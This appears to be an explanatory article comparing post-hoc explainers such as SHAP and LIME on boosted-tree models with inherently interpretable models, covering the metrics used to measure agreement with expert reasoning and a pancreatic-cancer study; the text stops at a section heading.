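# Post-hoc explainers on black-box models and inherently interpretable models: do their explanations match how a human would reason?

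## What is being compared?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that aims to make a predictive model's output understandable to people. Much of it concerns tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, an input variable such as age or tumour stage. A model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new ones. Anyone acting on such a prediction may want to know which features produced it and whether a competent person would have used the same ones.

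Some analysts build a transparent (or inherently interpretable) model, whose structure a person can read. Others train a black-box model, which is too large or complex for a person to follow from input to output, and then apply a post-hoc explainer, a separate method that estimates which features drove the model's outputs. On tabular data the black box is usually a set of gradient-boosted trees, and SHAP and LIME are two popular explainers.

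### How boosted trees reach a prediction

A decision tree is a series of tests on the features, such as whether the patient is over 60 and, if so, whether the tumour is larger than two centimetres. Each chain of answers ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. A single small tree predicts rather crudely. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) set out gradient boosting, a general procedure for building an accurate model by adding up many crude ones.

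For a numerical outcome, the procedure starts by predicting the average outcome for every case. It then computes each case's residual, the true outcome minus the current prediction, and fits a small tree to the residuals. Each leaf of that tree holds the average residual of the cases that land in it. The procedure adds the tree's output to the current predictions, recomputes the residuals and fits the next tree to them. Most implementations add only a fraction of each tree's output, so that no single tree has much influence. Suppose the average hospital stay is five days and one patient stayed nine, so her residual is four. The first tree places her in a leaf where residuals average three. If the fraction is one tenth, her prediction rises from 5 to 5.3 days and her residual falls to 3.7.

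XGBoost, the common implementation that Chen and Guestrin (2016) described, works the same way. A new case passes down every tree to one leaf in each, and the model sums the scores in those leaves. For a yes-or-no outcome, a further formula turns the sum into a probability.

A person could read any one of the trees, but the prediction is a sum over many of them, which is hard to follow. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained an XGBoost model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, using 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. The model had 530 trees, each up to ten tests deep, so a single prediction could depend on the answers to 5,300 tests. Keeping the trees small does not help much. In an earlier model of mortality, the same group limited every tree to three tests in a row and needed 7,000 trees. A feature such as age can appear in hundreds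 of them, each time with a different cut-off and below different earlier tests, so a reader cannot look up the effect of age in any one place. It is possible to list the path a case took through the trees, but Lundberg and colleagues dismissed this as unhelpful for models with many trees.

People accept this for the sake of accuracy. Boosted trees predicted better than both a linear model and a neural network on all three medical datasets in that 2019 work.

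### What a person can read

Transparent models come in several forms, and Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, survey the main ones. The oldest is the linear model:

*y* = *a*₀ + *k*₁*x*₁ + *k*₂*x*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*x*ₙ

In a linear model, each feature has one weight. The sign of the weight gives the direction of the effect, and its size gives the strength if the features share a common scale. A sparse linear model sets most of the weights to zero, leaving a short list of features that affect the prediction. The scorecards that lenders and hospitals use are linear models with round weights, in which each risk factor present adds a fixed number of points to a total.

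The weights a reader sees can still mislead. If two features are correlated, as height and weight are, the model's weights no longer show how much each feature contributes, because fitting can shift credit from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. A linear model is also too large for anyone to take in if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, as *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, points out.

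A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

*F*(*x*) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

An additive model gives the reader one graph per feature, and the reader adds up the heights. This suits curved relationships. In the mortality data that Lundberg and colleagues used, the risk of death was high at both low and high body mass index and lower in between. An additive model can fit this U shape, whereas a linear model can fit only a straight line. The basic form leaves out interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A later extension adds graphs for selected pairs of features, which adds to the reading time. With more than two possible outcomes, the graphs are harder to interpret because a feature can raise the score for one outcome and still lower its final probability, by raising the scores of the others more.

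The third common form is the single small decision tree, which a person reads by tracing one path from the top to a leaf. Its usual weakness is accuracy. A small tree misses many patterns, and a large one tends to overfit, meaning it fits accidents of the training data that do not recur in new cases. Traditional algorithms also choose each test greedily, from the top down, and cannot go back to repair an early choice. Newer algorithms instead search for the best tree of limited size. Boosted trees consist of the same parts as a single decision tree, but transparency depends on the number of parts, so a single tree with 500 leaves is hardly more transparent than a black box.

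### Scores for the whole model

A post-hoc explainer usually delivers a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for how much it contributed. The main methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to check by hand. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) provides one, a tree that predicts the risk of a disease by testing for fever first and then for cough. A patient with both symptoms gets a risk score of 80 and everybody else gets 0 (rounded from tiny non-zero values in the original). All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so each symptom is present half the time and the average output is 20. The recorded outcomes equal the predictions.

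Impurity importance comes from the training process itself. Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes are among the cases that reach a given point in the tree, usually as the variance when outcomes are numerical. Every split reduces impurity, and the method credits the reduction to the feature tested. Among all patients, the outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 80 have a variance of 1,200. The fever test sends half the patients to a branch where every outcome is 0. On the other branch, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 80, a variance of 1,600, which counts as 800 because only half the patients are there. Fever is therefore credited with 1,200 − 800 = 400. The cough test then removes the remaining 800, so cough is credited with 800. For boosted trees, the software adds up these reductions over every split in every tree. In XGBoost, the total is called "gain".

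Cough thus scores twice as high as fever, even though the model treats the two symptoms exactly the same. The difference comes entirely from the order of the tests. If the tree had tested cough first, the scores would have been reversed.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's loss (its average error) rises when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases and leaves everything else alone. It does not use the model's internals. In the example, the loss starts at zero. Shuffling the cough column gives about half the patients a wrong value, but this changes the prediction only for those with fever. About a quarter of all predictions are therefore wrong by 80 points, and the average squared error is about 6,400 ÷ 4 = 1,600. Shuffling fever gives the same result, so the two symptoms are equally important by this measure.

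Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the same idea as a ratio, the loss after scrambling divided by the loss before, and call it model reliance. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio is undefined for the toy tree, whose loss before scrambling is zero. Fisher and colleagues caution that the score describes only one model, and that another model that predicts almost equally well may rely on entirely different features. This caution applies to every score of this kind.

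### Scores for one case

Impurity and permutation importance are global explanations, which describe a model's behavior over a whole dataset. A doctor treating a particular patient needs a local explanation, which describes a single prediction. LIME and SHAP are both fundamentally local methods.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, assumes that even a highly nonlinear model is nearly linear close to any single case. It makes many altered copies of the case to be explained, for instance by switching some features off at random, and records the black box's output for each copy. It then weights each copy by its similarity to the original case and fits a sparse linear model to these outputs, with a limit on the number of features. The linear model's weights are the explanation.

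If switching off a symptom means that the patient does not have it, there are only four possible versions of the patient with fever and cough. The black box outputs 80 for the version with both symptoms and 0 for the other three. If all four count equally, the best-fitting linear model starts at −20 and adds 40 for each symptom. The symptoms get equal scores, but the patient's total is 60 rather than the black box's 80. Giving more weight to the version with both symptoms narrows the gap. The user or the software has to choose that weight, and different choices lead to different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, but they note that one can measure the fit on the altered copies and report it with the explanation.

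SHAP instead uses cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its members. It treats the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start with the model's average output, the best guess about a patient about whom nothing is known. They then reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in the expected output.

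For the patient with both symptoms, the starting point is 20. If fever is added first, the expected output rises to 40, because half of all patients with fever also have a cough and score 80. Fever gets 20 points, and cough gets 40 for raising the output from 40 to 80. If cough is added first, cough gets 20 and fever gets 40. SHAP averages over all possible orders so that the credit doesn't depend on which symptom is added first, and each symptom receives (20 + 40) ÷ 2 = 30. Participants in the 2018 paper's small user study also gave this equal split most often.

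The general formula is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *M* features, and *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out feature *i*. The term *f*ₓ(*S*) stands for the expected output when only the features in *S* are known, so the square bracket holds the change that feature *i* makes when it joins that group. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. With two features there are just two groups to consider for fever, the empty one and the one that contains cough, and the fraction is ½ for both:

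*φ*(fever) = ½ (40 − 20) + ½ (80 − 40) = 10 + 20 = 30

The calculation for cough is identical, and 20 + 30 + 30 gives back the output of 80. The same arithmetic works for the other patients:

| Patient | Model's output | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | +30 | +30 |
| Fever only | 0 | +10 | −30 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | +10 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 |

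In each row, the two SHAP values and the average output of 20 add up to the model's output. An absent symptom also gets a score. For the patient who has only a fever, the missing cough lowers the risk. Analysts commonly compute a feature's global score by averaging its absolute SHAP values over all cases. Here that score is 20 for both fever and cough.

Such averages can hide large differences between people. In the mortality model with 7,000 trees, high blood pressure changed the prediction a lot for a minority of people and very little for the rest, which a single global score cannot show. Anyone comparing a model with an expert therefore has to keep global and local explanations separate. A specialist's list of the factors that generally matter corresponds to a global explanation, and her reasons for a decision about one patient correspond to a local one. A transparent model such as a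 decision tree provides both, because the whole tree is the global explanation and one path through it is a local explanation.

Lundberg and Lee favoured the Shapley value because it is the only additive attribution with three properties. The scores add up to the output, which those from the equal-weight LIME fit above did not. A feature missing from the input scores zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's score never falls. This third property is called consistency. Impurity importance lacks it, as a second tree in the 2018 paper shows. That tree tests cough first and adds 10 points to the risk of anyone with a cough, so the four outputs become 0, 0, 10 and 90. Cough now matters more than fever. Its permutation importance rises from 1,600 to 2,050, and its SHAP value for the patient with both symptoms rises from 30 to 35, but its impurity importance drops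 from 800 to 625, below that of fever.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula covers every possible group of features, and 30 features already make more than a billion groups. For most kinds of model, SHAP therefore estimates the values. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the result approaches the Shapley values. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a fast way to calculate the exact values in 2018, which took 0.08 seconds for one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features. That speed partly explains why SHAP and boosted trees so often appear together. The values are exact only under a chosen rule for averaging over the features that count as unknown, and the software offers more than one such rule.

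### Plausible and faithful explanations

Suppose an explainer names age and tumour stage as the reasons for a model's prediction, and an oncologist agrees. The model may still not have used either one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the field's two terms for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the definitions apply to other models too.

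Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of a model whose explanations can be convincing without being faithful. A second component writes out reasons for each prediction. The developers train this component on reasons that people have written, so it learns to produce text that people find sensible, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, presumably because an explanation that looked odd would put the judge on her guard.

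The opposite can happen too. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. Among the words that LIME named as reasons were "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Readers would find this explanation implausible, but the training data support it, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere, so a more human-looking explanation would have been worse.

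Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and faithfulness by design is central to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument for preferring transparent models. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. They point to attention weights in language models, which some researchers had taken for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. There seems to be little room for doubt with a short decision tree or scorecard, because a reader can redo the whole computation on paper.

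Even a perfectly faithful explanation can include features that are irrelevant to the outcome. In a 2019 simulation, Lundberg and colleagues took real health records and generated an artificial risk of death that depended only on age and body mass index. When the effect of body mass index was nearly linear, a sparse linear model did well. As they bent the effect into a U, the linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features that helped it approximate the curve. The boosted trees used only age and body mass index throughout. Someone reading the linear model would have seen accurately what it computed, including its use of features that had no bearing on the outcome.

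A transparent model is its own explanation, while a black box needs a second method to explain it, which may do so accurately or not. Either model may use features that an expert would not. Researchers can measure which explanation is closer to the expert's reasoning once they have decided whose reasoning to use as the reference and how to score agreement.

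## How is a match with human reasoning measured?

A claim that an explanation matches human reasoning can mean three things. One is that the explainer divides credit for a prediction among the features as people would if they could see the model. Another is that the model relies on the features an expert would use. The third is that the relationship between those features and the prediction has the direction and shape an expert expects, so that predicted risk rises steadily with blood pressure, for example.

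A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from blood pressure and cholesterol alone. A cardiologist would accept both features. But if the predicted risk falls as blood pressure rises, perhaps because most patients with high readings were already being treated, she would reject the direction of that effect. SHAP could still divide the credit between the two features in a way that seems fair to people who have seen the model's formula, even if the formula makes no medical sense.

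### Dividing the credit as people do

Lundberg and colleagues tested the first kind of match in 2018 with the fever-and-cough tree. They recruited 34 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, without selecting for knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw the tree and learned that it gave the risk of a certain disease. For a patient with both symptoms, the risk had risen from a prior of 20 to 80. The participants divided the 60-point increase between fever and cough, using any numbers they liked.

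The most common answer was SHAP's equal split of 30 points each. A smaller group gave more to fever, the symptom the tree tests first. Fewer still gave more to cough. The Saabas method, an earlier explainer for trees, also gives more to cough. It follows the patient down the tree and credits each test with the change in the average output. The fever test raises the average from 20 to 40 and the cough test from 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40.

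This is rather weak support for SHAP. The tree treats the two symptoms identically, so many other rules also produce an equal split, including the equal-weight LIME fit in the previous section. The published results cover only this tree. The paper's second tree, in which a cough adds 10 points, would distinguish the methods better because, for a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives 30 points to fever and 35 to cough, while the Saabas method gives 40 to fever and 25 to cough.

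The participants could also see the entire model, which is impossible with hundreds of trees. The researchers did not ask them whether fever and cough were sensible signs of the unnamed disease. The study tested whether SHAP's arithmetic seems natural, so it provides no evidence about whether a model reasons like a doctor.

### Where the expert reference comes from

Testing the second kind of match requires an expert's list, ranking or rating of features to compare with the explanation. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, defines plausibility as alignment with a human explanation that serves as the ground truth. In its tabular example, an explanation of a heart-disease model is plausible if it gives high blood pressure and cholesterol as important factors, in line with established medical knowledge.

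The form of the human reference limits what an analyst can compare. If experts rate every feature on a scale, two features can tie, and the ratings show how far apart the others are. A ranking forces experts to order features even when they have no preference. If guidelines list the relevant factors without ranking them, the analyst can check only whether a feature appears on the list. For text and images, annotators usually highlight the words or outline the regions that justify the answer.

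It also matters whether the experts give their opinion before they see the model's features. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used hospital records from Queensland to compare models with expert opinion. One task was to predict which children would return to hospital within 30 days. For this task, senior health care administrators had named five predictors: previous inpatient visits, previous emergency visits, age, an index of socioeconomic status and whether the stay lasted longer than a day.

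The other task was to predict which adult patients would deteriorate on the ward. Brankovic and colleagues argued that the leading features agreed with the signs that experienced clinicians recognise, such as level of consciousness and oxygen saturation. Another leading feature was the number of vital signs staff had recorded, which the researchers interpreted as a mark of how much care the patient was already receiving. A clinician might find that feature sensible once it is pointed out but never have listed it herself, so a reference that experts supply in advance is a stricter test.

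Some references do not record anybody's reasoning. Lago and colleagues demonstrated their plausibility measure on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion at a known position, and used that position as the reference. A radiologist would presumably point to the lesion too, but she might also look at the tissue around it. An expert's own list may not match her reasoning either, because people cannot always report how they reach their judgements.

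### Scoring two lists

The simplest score is top-*k* feature agreement, the share of features that two lists of length *k* have in common. Rank agreement, a stricter score, is the share of the *k* positions at which both lists have the same feature. Brankovic and colleagues took both scores from earlier work on how much explainers agree with one another, but the scores work just as well for comparing an explainer with an expert.

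Suppose a cardiologist ranks her five most important features, and two explainers each produce a top five:

| Rank | Cardiologist | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Postcode | Smoking |
| 2 | Blood pressure | Age | Cholesterol |
| 3 | Cholesterol | Blood pressure | Blood pressure |
| 4 | Smoking | Cholesterol | Age |
| 5 | Diabetes | Smoking | Postcode |

Both explainers list four of the cardiologist's five features, so their feature agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. Neither lists any feature in the same position as she does, so their rank agreement is 0. But explainer A lists the four features in her order, each one place lower because postcode came first, while explainer B lists them in reverse.

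A rank correlation picks up this difference. The usual one is Spearman's:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of features and *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. When the four shared features are ranked from 1 to 4, explainer A's ranks match the cardiologist's, so its correlation is 1. Explainer B's ranks differ from the cardiologist's by 3, 1, 1 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/60 = −1.

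Rank correlation also has faults. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports criticisms of both Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau, a similar measure based on how many pairs of features two rankings put in the same order. One difficulty is that, in a model with 100 features, a correlation covering all of them depends mostly on the order of features that hardly affect the prediction and about which the expert may have no opinion.

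High feature agreement with low rank agreement also occurs in practice. For the readmission task, Brankovic and colleagues list the top five features by SHAP and by the weights of a sparse linear model. Three features appear on both lists, but only the first, the number of previous inpatient stays, has the same rank. Feature agreement is therefore 0.6 and rank agreement 0.2.

Whether a feature agreement of 0.6 is good depends on how many features were available. A random list of *k* features out of *M* has an expected feature agreement of *k*/*M*. A random top five would average 0.5 with ten features, but about 0.002 with the 2,185 features of the hospital-procedure model in the previous section. Reports of feature agreement should therefore state both *k* and *M*.

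Measuring overlap also requires deciding when two features are the same. Brankovic and colleagues count at least three of the administrators' five predictors among SHAP's top five. Two match fairly clearly, previous inpatient stays and length of stay, but a third match requires a looser reading. The remaining entries are the number of different pathology tests, an unassigned elective status and "planned the same day". With only five features per list, one doubtful match changes the score by 0.2.

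For highlighted words and regions, the standard score is intersection over union, or the Jaccard index. It divides the amount that both the explainer and the annotator marked by the amount that at least one of them marked. If the annotator highlights 40 words, the explainer highlights 60 and they share 30, the score is 30 ÷ (40 + 60 − 30), or about 0.43. The same ratio works for lists of features, and a weighted version accounts for the size of each feature's score. A cruder alternative, the pointing game, checks only whether a point the explainer picks lies inside the annotator's region.

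Lago and colleagues used intersection over union to measure how much the heatmaps from two methods overlapped with lesions in an image. Heatmaps from Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see how the output changes, overlapped far more than those from Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's main patterns of activation. This difference can be attributed to the methods because both were applied to the same network. If two heatmaps come from different networks, a difference in overlap may be due to the networks.

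### Checking direction and shape

All of these scores ignore the direction of an effect. A model that treats high blood pressure as protective can still have blood pressure among its top five features. Testing the third kind of match requires examining the effect itself, which is easiest with the curves of a generalised additive model.

In an expert review of such a model, the analyst shows the specialist each curve and the number of cases behind each part of it. The specialist checks whether the curve rises and falls where it should, whether it levels off at a believable point, and whether it has jumps or dips with no medical explanation. For body mass index, for example, she might expect high risk at both ends and would object to a straight line. A sharp dip at age 87 based on a handful of patients is probably noise. The analyst can report the share of curves she accepted, or ask her to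 sketch the expected curves before the review and then compare them with the model's.

A strangely shaped curve may not mean much by itself, because part of one feature's effect can appear in the curve of a correlated feature, just as it can appear in that feature's weight in a linear model. Specialists are also good at explaining a curve once they have seen it, which is a reason to ask for their sketches before showing them the curves.

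An analyst can estimate similar curves for a black box, which has none of its own. To make a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets one feature to the same value in every case, records the model's average output and repeats this for other values. The analyst can also average a feature's SHAP values within ranges of that feature, such as ages 20 to 30 and 30 to 40.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built an interactive tool around this second idea. It explains a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many trees grown on different random samples of the data. The tool shows a grid for each of three explainers (LIME and two versions of SHAP), which the user compares with what she knows about the subject. Each row of a grid is a feature, and each column is a range of that feature's values. A cell's colour shows the average attribution in that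 range, red if it pushes the prediction towards the chosen class and blue if it pushes away. A square on the cell shows how many of the decision rules extracted from the trees involve that range.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tried the tool on 1,000 German credit applicants, using a forest of 200 trees. Under all three explainers, long loans and large amounts generally pushed the prediction towards bad credit risk. The rules showed the same direction, as a loan officer would probably expect. For a feature recording other instalment plans, the explainers all showed the same direction but the rules showed the opposite. However, the number of rules is a poor guide to the size of an effect, because a test deep inside a tree adds to the count even if very few cases reach it.

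Users of XALIGN judge the match by eye, without an agreement score. Three specialists, two in visualisation and one in meteorology, tried it in individual interviews on a model that predicted where weather simulations and observations disagree about ice in clouds. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made it, and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, whose subject knowledge the tool is supposed to draw on, had the most trouble relating the rules to the attributions. Three interviews give early feedback on the design but cannot show how often such a model meets an expert's expectations.

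### Asking people for a verdict

Researchers can also ask people directly what they think of an explanation, without using a reference. Nauta and colleagues found two common forms of this evaluation. In one, participants rate an explanation on qualities such as reasonableness, usefulness or trust. In the other, they compare explanations from different methods, or from a method and a human, and pick the better one.

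Such verdicts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what participants already expect over methods that describe the model more accurately. *Unifying VXAI*, a later review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), cites research in which ratings of the same explanation varied with the task and the participants' cultural background. A participant who finds an explanation odd also cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

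Biessmann and Treu (2021), in *A Turing Test for Transparency*, ask participants to guess whether a human or an explainer produced an explanation, rather than to rate it. The explainer passes if participants do no better than chance. In their experiment on text classification, most participants could not distinguish the human explanations from the generated ones, even though the models and explainers were basic.

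Biessmann and Treu do not treat passing the test as a good result, because they were concerned that people trust wrong predictions more readily when the explanation seems human. They proposed the test partly to measure that danger. The test is also easier to pass than a comparison with an expert's list, because an explanation only has to look like something a person might have produced. It can pass even if no competent person would have given those reasons for that case.

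### Language models as judges

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and some researchers now use language models instead. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade explanations of four kinds of tabular model: logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes), random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, permutation importance, partial dependence plots and DiCE, which searches for changes to a case that would alter the prediction. In each prompt, they asked GPT-5.4 to answer as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user without a technical background, and to give grades from 1 to 7 on eight qualities.

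The study produced 17,252 sets of grades, and the main analysis covers the 9,988 for explanations presented as text alone. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues report effect sizes as *ω*², which estimates how much of the variation in the grades a factor accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The values for five of the qualities were as follows:

| Quality graded | Effect of explainer | Effect of persona | Effect of model type |
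|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | .869 | .071 | .056 |
| Transparency | .814 | .037 | .283 |
| Perceived simplicity | .189 | .711 | .004 |
| Interpretability | .135 | .630 | .007 |
| Clarity | .109 | .596 | .005 |

The faithfulness grade depended almost entirely on the choice of explainer. SHAP scored highest and LIME lowest, with a gap of 2.23 points. But the prompt named the explainer, and GPT-5.4 could not check the explanation against the explained model's computations, so its grades may largely reflect descriptions of each method in its training data.

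A comparison with a technical measure gives some reason to suspect this. The measure is how much the model's output changes when features are removed in order of their claimed importance. Its correlation with the faithfulness grades for SHAP and LIME was only −.127. The grades correlated more strongly, at up to .749, with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues concede that this may be partly because SHAP was both more stable and better graded than LIME.

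The persona effects are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 gives lower grades for simplicity when told to answer as an end user, but it is unclear whether real end users would do the same.

To check GPT-5.4's grades against human opinion, 48 people rated six explanations about one telephone company customer. The explanations covered two predictions of whether the customer would leave, one from a neural network and one from an XGBoost model. Four of the six were text alone, and comparing the average human and GPT-5.4 grades for these four on eight qualities gave 32 pairs. The correlation across all 32 pairs was .693. Part of that could arise because people and GPT-5.4 both grade some qualities higher than others, regardless of the explanation. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from −.894 for actionability (how far an explanation helps with the next step) to 1.000 for perceived simplicity,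 but each of these figures is based on only four explanations.

A more basic limitation of XAI-Arena is that none of its eight qualities concerns agreement with domain knowledge. Also, 9,504 of the 9,988 sets of grades in the main analysis are for artificial datasets whose columns represent nothing real, so there is no expert opinion for an explanation to match. XAI-Arena may be useful for screening how clearly explanations come across, but it does not test plausibility in the sense used here.

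### Plausibility among other criteria

Reviews of the field treat agreement with people as one criterion among many. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation. They place plausibility under "coherence", meaning how well the explanation fits prior knowledge and beliefs. They place faithfulness under "correctness" and insist on measuring it separately from plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues also separate plausibility from fidelity, their word for faithfulness. Their other five criteria are parsimony, coverage, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

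In practice, evaluation has been less careful. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a new method for explaining models. A third offered only selected examples that looked convincing as evidence. Another 73 measured just one of the twelve properties, often coherence. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer than a quarter of those involved domain experts, so about one paper in twenty consulted the people whose reasoning the explanation might have to match.

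The 2025 review covers 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations without human participants, and sorts them into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups measure fidelity directly and twelve measure plausibility. The largest group by far, with 119 references, consists of comparisons with a known correct explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues list it under both fidelity and plausibility.

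The overlap between an explanation and a reference can measure faithfulness or plausibility, depending on where the reference comes from. An analyst can generate artificial data by a known rule, train a model on them, and use the rule as the reference. If the model's predictions are almost perfect, it has probably learned the rule, and an explanation that recovers the rule is probably faithful. When the reference comes from annotators or clinicians, the same overlap score measures plausibility, because the model may not have used the features they marked.

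## Which came closer to oncologists, boosted trees or a decision tree?

In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics*, Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees and a single decision tree on data from the same pancreatic cancer patients to predict whether a patient had received chemotherapy. They applied impurity importance, permutation importance, SHAP and LIME to both kinds of model, then compared the results with oncologists' ratings and a medical guideline.

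XGBoost scored higher than the decision tree in all 24 comparisons (four explainers, three sets of features and two references). Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues suggest that one could call XGBoost's behaviour more "human" because it takes more information into account. But most of its lead comes from the number of features each model uses.

The project began with a short conference paper, *Understanding Machine Learning Explainability Models in the context of Pancreatic Cancer Treatment* (2023), which compared explanations with a standard set of treatment rules. The full study first appeared as a 2024 preprint under its present title, and some results changed before publication.

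### Patients, features and references

The data come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research programme that has collected genetic and clinical data on more than 11,000 tumours. Its pancreatic cancer project covers 185 patients. Of the 181 with complete records, 117 (65%) had received chemotherapy. The models learned to predict doctors' decisions about chemotherapy, which may not have been the best ones for the patients.

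Each record had 158 features. The researchers removed those that were mostly empty, redundant or unrelated to the treatment decision, which left 27. A panel of oncologists then rated each feature's relevance to prescribing chemotherapy as 1 (highly relevant), 2 (relevant) or 3 (barely relevant). Six features, including gender, race and smoking history, have no rating. The panel discussed each feature until its members agreed, so the study has one rating per feature and doesn't measure how much individual oncologists differ.

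The second reference is the pancreatic cancer guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. The guideline consists of flowcharts and does not rank features, so the researchers traced the decisions that lead to chemotherapy, such as whether the cancer has spread to distant organs and whether surgeons can remove it, and roughly matched each decision to a feature. The guideline ratings are therefore partly the researchers' interpretation.

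They trained the models on three sets of features:

- The minimum set has five features. Four describe how advanced the cancer is: T (the size and extent of the tumour), N (spread to nearby lymph nodes), M (spread to distant parts of the body) and the overall stage. The fifth is age.
- The recommended set has 14 features, all of which the oncologists rated 1 or 2. It leaves out three highly rated features that doctors learn only after treatment, such as whether a new tumour appeared.
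- The maximum set has all 27 features, including those three.

For the minimum set, the ratings from the two references and two of the explainers were as follows. A dash means the explainer gave the feature no importance.

| Feature | Oncologists | Guideline | Impurity, XGBoost | Impurity, tree | SHAP, XGBoost | SHAP, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
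| T | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| N | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| M | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 | – |

The two references, the oncologists' ratings and the researchers' reading of the guideline, differ on three of the five features. The oncologists gave M the top rating and T the lowest, while the researchers' reading puts both in the middle.

### How well the models predicted

Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues trained a decision tree, an XGBoost model of 40 or 50 small trees and a random forest on each set. Their accuracies, meaning the share of correct predictions, were low:

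| Feature set | Decision tree | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (5) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Recommended (14) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maximum (27) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The best of these models, with an accuracy of 0.66, seems to have beaten a fixed guess by a small margin. Predicting chemotherapy for all 181 patients would be right 65% of the time, but the test set may have had a different balance. The study does not describe that set, but the published accuracy, precision and recall fit one of about 56 patients with nearly equal treated and untreated groups, for instance 29 and 27. A fixed guess would then be right for about half of them, while the best model would be right for 37, a margin of only eight patients. The researchers also tried several settings for each model and kept the most accurate, which inflates the result if they chose and tested on the same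 patients.

They chose to accept the low accuracy. In earlier work they had raised it by more than 10 percent, partly by adding synthetic cases, but here they worried that such cases would introduce false correlations and distort the explanations.

The low accuracy still affects the comparison. If a model has learned little about who receives chemotherapy, an explanation of it partly describes accidents of the training data. Many other models would probably predict about as well, and Fisher and colleagues warned that such models might rely on different features. A second tree trained on a slightly different sample of patients could have matched the oncologists better or worse.

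### Weighted Jaccard similarity

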